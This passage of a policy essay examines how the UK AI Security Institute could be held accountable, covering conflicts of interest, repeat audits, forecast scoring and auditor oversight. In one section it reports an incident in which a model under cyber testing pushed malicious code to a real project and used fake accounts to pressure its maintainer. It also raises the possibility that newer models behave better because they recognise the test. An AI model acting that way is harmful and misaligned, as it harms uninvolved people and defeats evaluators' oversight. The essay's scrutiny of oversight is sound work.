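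In September, the chair of the science committee wrote to the AI minister about a similar conflict at ARIA, a public research funder whose own chair had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether some conflicts are too serious for a person to manage by sitting out decisions. That question is worth asking about AISI too.

AISI is also close to ministers. It sits in the Cabinet Office, which now leads on AI adoption across the civil service, so the same department encourages officials to use AI and houses the people who test it. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her two roles meant that an urgent warning could reach the prime minister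 quickly, but also that she was advising on how to respond to findings she had helped to produce.

AI Now, a research institute, criticised AISI's partnership with a defence laboratory when ministers announced AISI's new name in 2025. It saw a shift towards military use of systems that carry their own security risks.

According to All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, AISI says it is an independent evaluator and doesn't declare any system safe. AISI presents its close work with developers as a strength because it sees how they build models and can support their safety decisions. Those benefits may be real, but they wouldn't reassure someone who worries that working so closely with developers makes AISI less independent.

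ControlAI wants to turn AISI into an independent regulator. Legal powers would make it less dependent on the companies, but its mistakes would do more damage. At present, a wrong finding does little more than embarrass a developer. A regulator could block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. Any law that gives AISI more power should therefore also specify who checks its work.

### When the tester causes the incident

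In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people uninvolved in the tests. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). AISI says nobody was harmed.

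The AI Security Institute (AISI) published an incident report in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of tests, introduced with help from Britain's cybersecurity agency. AISI resumed most of its testing around the start of October. The AI minister also told Parliament about the incident (Narayan, *Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). AISI responded much faster than Ofsted did after Ruth Perry's death, when a review took more than a year and a half to appear.

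Two organisations analysed the models' behaviour: AISI, which ran the test, and Anthropic, which made Claude Mythos 5. Each had an interest in where the blame fell. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The two explanations were better training and the newer models recognising the test. If the second is right, the newer models may be no safer.

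### Judging AISI by what changes

Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI highly effective, partly because it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. That is better evidence than a count of tests, but it doesn't show what would have happened without AISI. The developers might have found the same faults a week later, or left them unfixed after AISI reported them.

A developer could help to measure AISI's effect by giving a third party a sealed list of the faults it already knows about before AISI starts testing. Suppose AISI then reports 40 faults, of which 25 are on the list and 15 are new. If a retest three months later shows that the developer has fixed 12 of the new ones, 12 is a much better measure of AISI's effect than 40.

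The method would miss AISI's deterrent effect, because a company may search harder when it knows AISI is coming, and the faults it finds that way would be on the sealed list. AISI might also report trivial faults to raise its score, so somebody else should grade each fault's severity.

Secrecy is a small problem here because AISI can publish the totals without describing any fault. The retests would take staff time, but AISI can run many of them automatically. Measuring how well AISI informs ministers would be harder. The fairest approach may be to record officials' plans before each major briefing and their actions afterwards.

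### Predictions that somebody can score

In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) suggest that before training a model, developers should state what they expect it to be able to do, so that auditors can compare the forecast with the result. A public AI safety body could also state its own judgements in advance, so that others can compare them with what happens.

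AISI has already published something close to a forecast. Narayan reports AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. On that trend, models that could manage four-hour tasks one May would manage eight-hour tasks by October and sixteen-hour tasks by the following March. The newest models were well above the trend when AISI published it, so a forecast based on the trend alone might have been too low.

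Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

If events that AISI rates at 80% happen 80% of the time, its average score will be 0.16. But luck has a large effect on a short record. AISI would need about 30 unrelated predictions before its expected lead over a coin-tosser was twice the standard error. It could make that many in a year without much work, but it shouldn't choose all the questions itself, because it could pick easy ones.

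Warnings also make predictions harder to score. If AISI predicts that a model will help criminals break into banks, and the developer fixes the model because of that warning, the prediction will turn out to be wrong. AISI should therefore make some of its predictions conditional, for example on the developer releasing the model unchanged.

Some forecasts would be dangerous to publish. AISI could instead publish a cryptographic hash of each one, a short code calculated from the forecast's text plus some random characters. Nobody can work out the forecast from the code, but once AISI reveals the text and the random characters, anyone can check that AISI hasn't altered the forecast. A parliamentary committee would need to count the hashed forecasts, because otherwise AISI could hash ten contradictory ones and reveal only the one that came true.

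### A second team

In Gujarat's back-checks, a second team measured the same pollution again. Brundage and colleagues suggest a close equivalent for AI testing, in which a separate auditor with the same access would repeat some audits. They have private auditors in mind, but the idea suits public bodies at least as well.

If AISI carried out 40 evaluations a year and eight had a serious error, a second team that repeated four at random would have a 61% chance of finding at least one error, assuming it always spots an error in an evaluation it repeats. Repeating eight would raise that to 86%. AISI should finish its evaluations before it learns which ones the second team will repeat.

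The July incident suggests that rerunning a test is easier than interpreting the results. Two teams may get the same numbers and explain them differently, as AISI and Anthropic apparently did. The second team should write its interpretation before it reads the first team's. It should also use different software for some of the tests. Several national institutes use Inspect, AISI's free testing tool, which makes tests easier to repeat, but a bug in Inspect could mislead both teams.

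Finding a second team is difficult because its members need security clearance as well as expertise. Ten other countries have similar institutes, but September's dispute shows that governments may not want to share models. University researchers with clearance or staff from another British agency might be suitable. Two repeats would still be much better than none if four are too many for a small field.

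### Contesting a finding in time

Ruth Perry, the head of Caversham Primary, had no clear way to raise a concern with anyone above the lead inspector, and the school could have fixed its problems before Ofsted published the report. A developer should get a draft of AISI's findings and a few days to correct factual errors. Brundage and colleagues would include the company's objections in the final record and send unresolved disputes to arbitration, without delaying the audit for long.

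Five working days for corrections and ten for arbitration seems reasonable when a company may release a new model within weeks. If the arbitrator runs late, AISI should publish on time and print the objection beside the finding. It should publish warnings about immediate danger without waiting for corrections or arbitration.

Manheim and colleagues argue that auditors should report a safety failure even if the company fixes it during the audit, because the failure shows something about how the company works. The report can give the dates of both the fault and the repair, which would also have been fairer to Caversham.

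Developers will complain only about harsh findings, just as schools complain only about low grades. AISI staff are more likely to know if a manager has softened a finding to please a minister or keep a company's cooperation. They need to be able to report this to someone outside the department who has security clearance and can read the evidence. Members of the public should also have a way to complain, since the software maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted was neither a developer of the model nor a member of AISI's staff.

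A part-time arbitrator could probably handle all the disputes, since AISI tests only a few companies. The arbitrator's decisions could stay secret where necessary, but AISI should publish how many disputes there were and how many it lost.

### Letting researchers into the records

The best evidence on Dutch school inspection exists because researchers could use the inspectorate's records. AISI should keep a standard record of each evaluation, including what access it asked for, what the company allowed, what it found and what the company changed.

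Researchers could then look for signs of the bias that critics worry about, for example by testing whether AISI's findings were milder for companies that gave it more access. The evidence would be weak with so few companies, and a company with little to hide might both offer more access and deserve milder findings. But a strong pattern would be worth investigating.

AISI sensibly keeps some of its methods confidential so that developers can't prepare for the tests. Researchers could study the confidential material in a secure room, as they do with tax and health records, and AISI could check their papers for secrets before publication. AISI shouldn't choose the researchers, because it might prefer friendly ones, but a research council could.

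Companies may share less if they know outsiders will read the records later, so AISI would have to agree the terms with them in advance. Manheim and colleagues think confidentiality agreements should be public, so readers know what an auditor can't tell them. AISI could publish its agreements now, which would take hardly any staff time.

### An auditor of auditors

Someone also has to check the private auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress set up the PCAOB in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The US securities regulator appoints the PCAOB's members and approves its standards.

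The AI version would be a non-profit that sets standards for auditors, inspects their work, and accredits them. It could fine an auditor or take away its accreditation. As a non-profit, it could pay more than the government does, which would help it hire people whom AI companies also want. A government would have the final say on its standards.

Brundage and colleagues would let several governments appoint and remove the board members of a public AI safety body, so that no single government controls it. They would also have it draw money from several sources and give a significant share of the board seats to people from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Until a law creates such a body, they want companies, insurers and philanthropists to fund public reports, at least quarterly, on the quality of audits.

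The proposal makes sense for private auditors but fits public bodies less well. A non-profit can take away a firm's accreditation, but it can hardly close a government institute. The non-profit could still inspect AISI's work and publish its findings, if ministers agreed. Governments that disagree about access to models may also struggle to run a board together.

Manheim and colleagues propose an audit standards board to set standards for how auditors work. They argue that fixed standards go out of date too quickly, since ChatGPT's underlying models and the ways people could use it both changed within about a year. The board would keep revising its standards with help from developers, regulators and the public. It would need developers' knowledge but would have to stop them from writing easy rules, and Manheim and colleagues acknowledge that industries have captured regulators elsewhere.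 A good standard isn't evidence that audits reduce harm, so the board should also require auditors to collect that evidence.

AISI could do part of this job in Britain. Stein and colleagues recommend that public institutes review other auditors' work and run the most safety-critical model tests themselves. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help British auditing firms grow, in an industry that the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. Reviewing auditors conflicts with helping them grow, because a body that promotes an industry has a reason to keep quiet about its bad firms. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's plan would reduce this conflict by having a separate national accreditation service certify the firms.

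### Who checks the last checker?

If auditors need an overseer, the overseer presumably needs one too, and the chain could go on forever, with fewer mistakes left for each extra layer to find. If auditors miss 20 serious faults out of 100 and a full second check catches half of them, 10 remain. A third check of the same quality would catch five more, and a fourth only two or three, though each might cost as much as the first.

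This assumes that the layers make unrelated mistakes. If a model recognises every test it is given, four teams using the same kind of test may all miss the same fault. Adding a different kind of check is therefore usually better than adding another inspector after the second layer. A researcher reading old records, an employee reporting a softened finding and an auditor asking where the money went would notice different things.

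The people and institutions that oversee a public AI safety body can also check each other, so none of them needs final authority. A court can overrule the overseer, MPs can question the minister who appointed it, and voters can remove both the MPs and the minister. This can reasonably be enough oversight, as it is for courts and armies, provided that people with no stake in the result can see enough to notice when something has gone wrong.

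Ofsted's history shows that answering to many institutions isn't enough. For three decades it answered to ministers, MPs, auditors and judges, but they hardly ever made it show that pupils learned more. Somebody needs a specific duty to ask for this evidence. Parliament could require AISI to report its effect on developers every year and require ministers to reply to any outside criticism within 56 days, the limit that applied to the coroner's report on the death of headteacher Ruth Perry.

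The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which produced *Guardrails for growth*, is well placed to start holding AISI to account without a new law. Its AI inquiry has no end date, and in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) it promises to return to unanswered questions and test what it hears against independent evidence. It could begin by asking how many of the faults AISI reported last year were new to the developer, and how many are still there.
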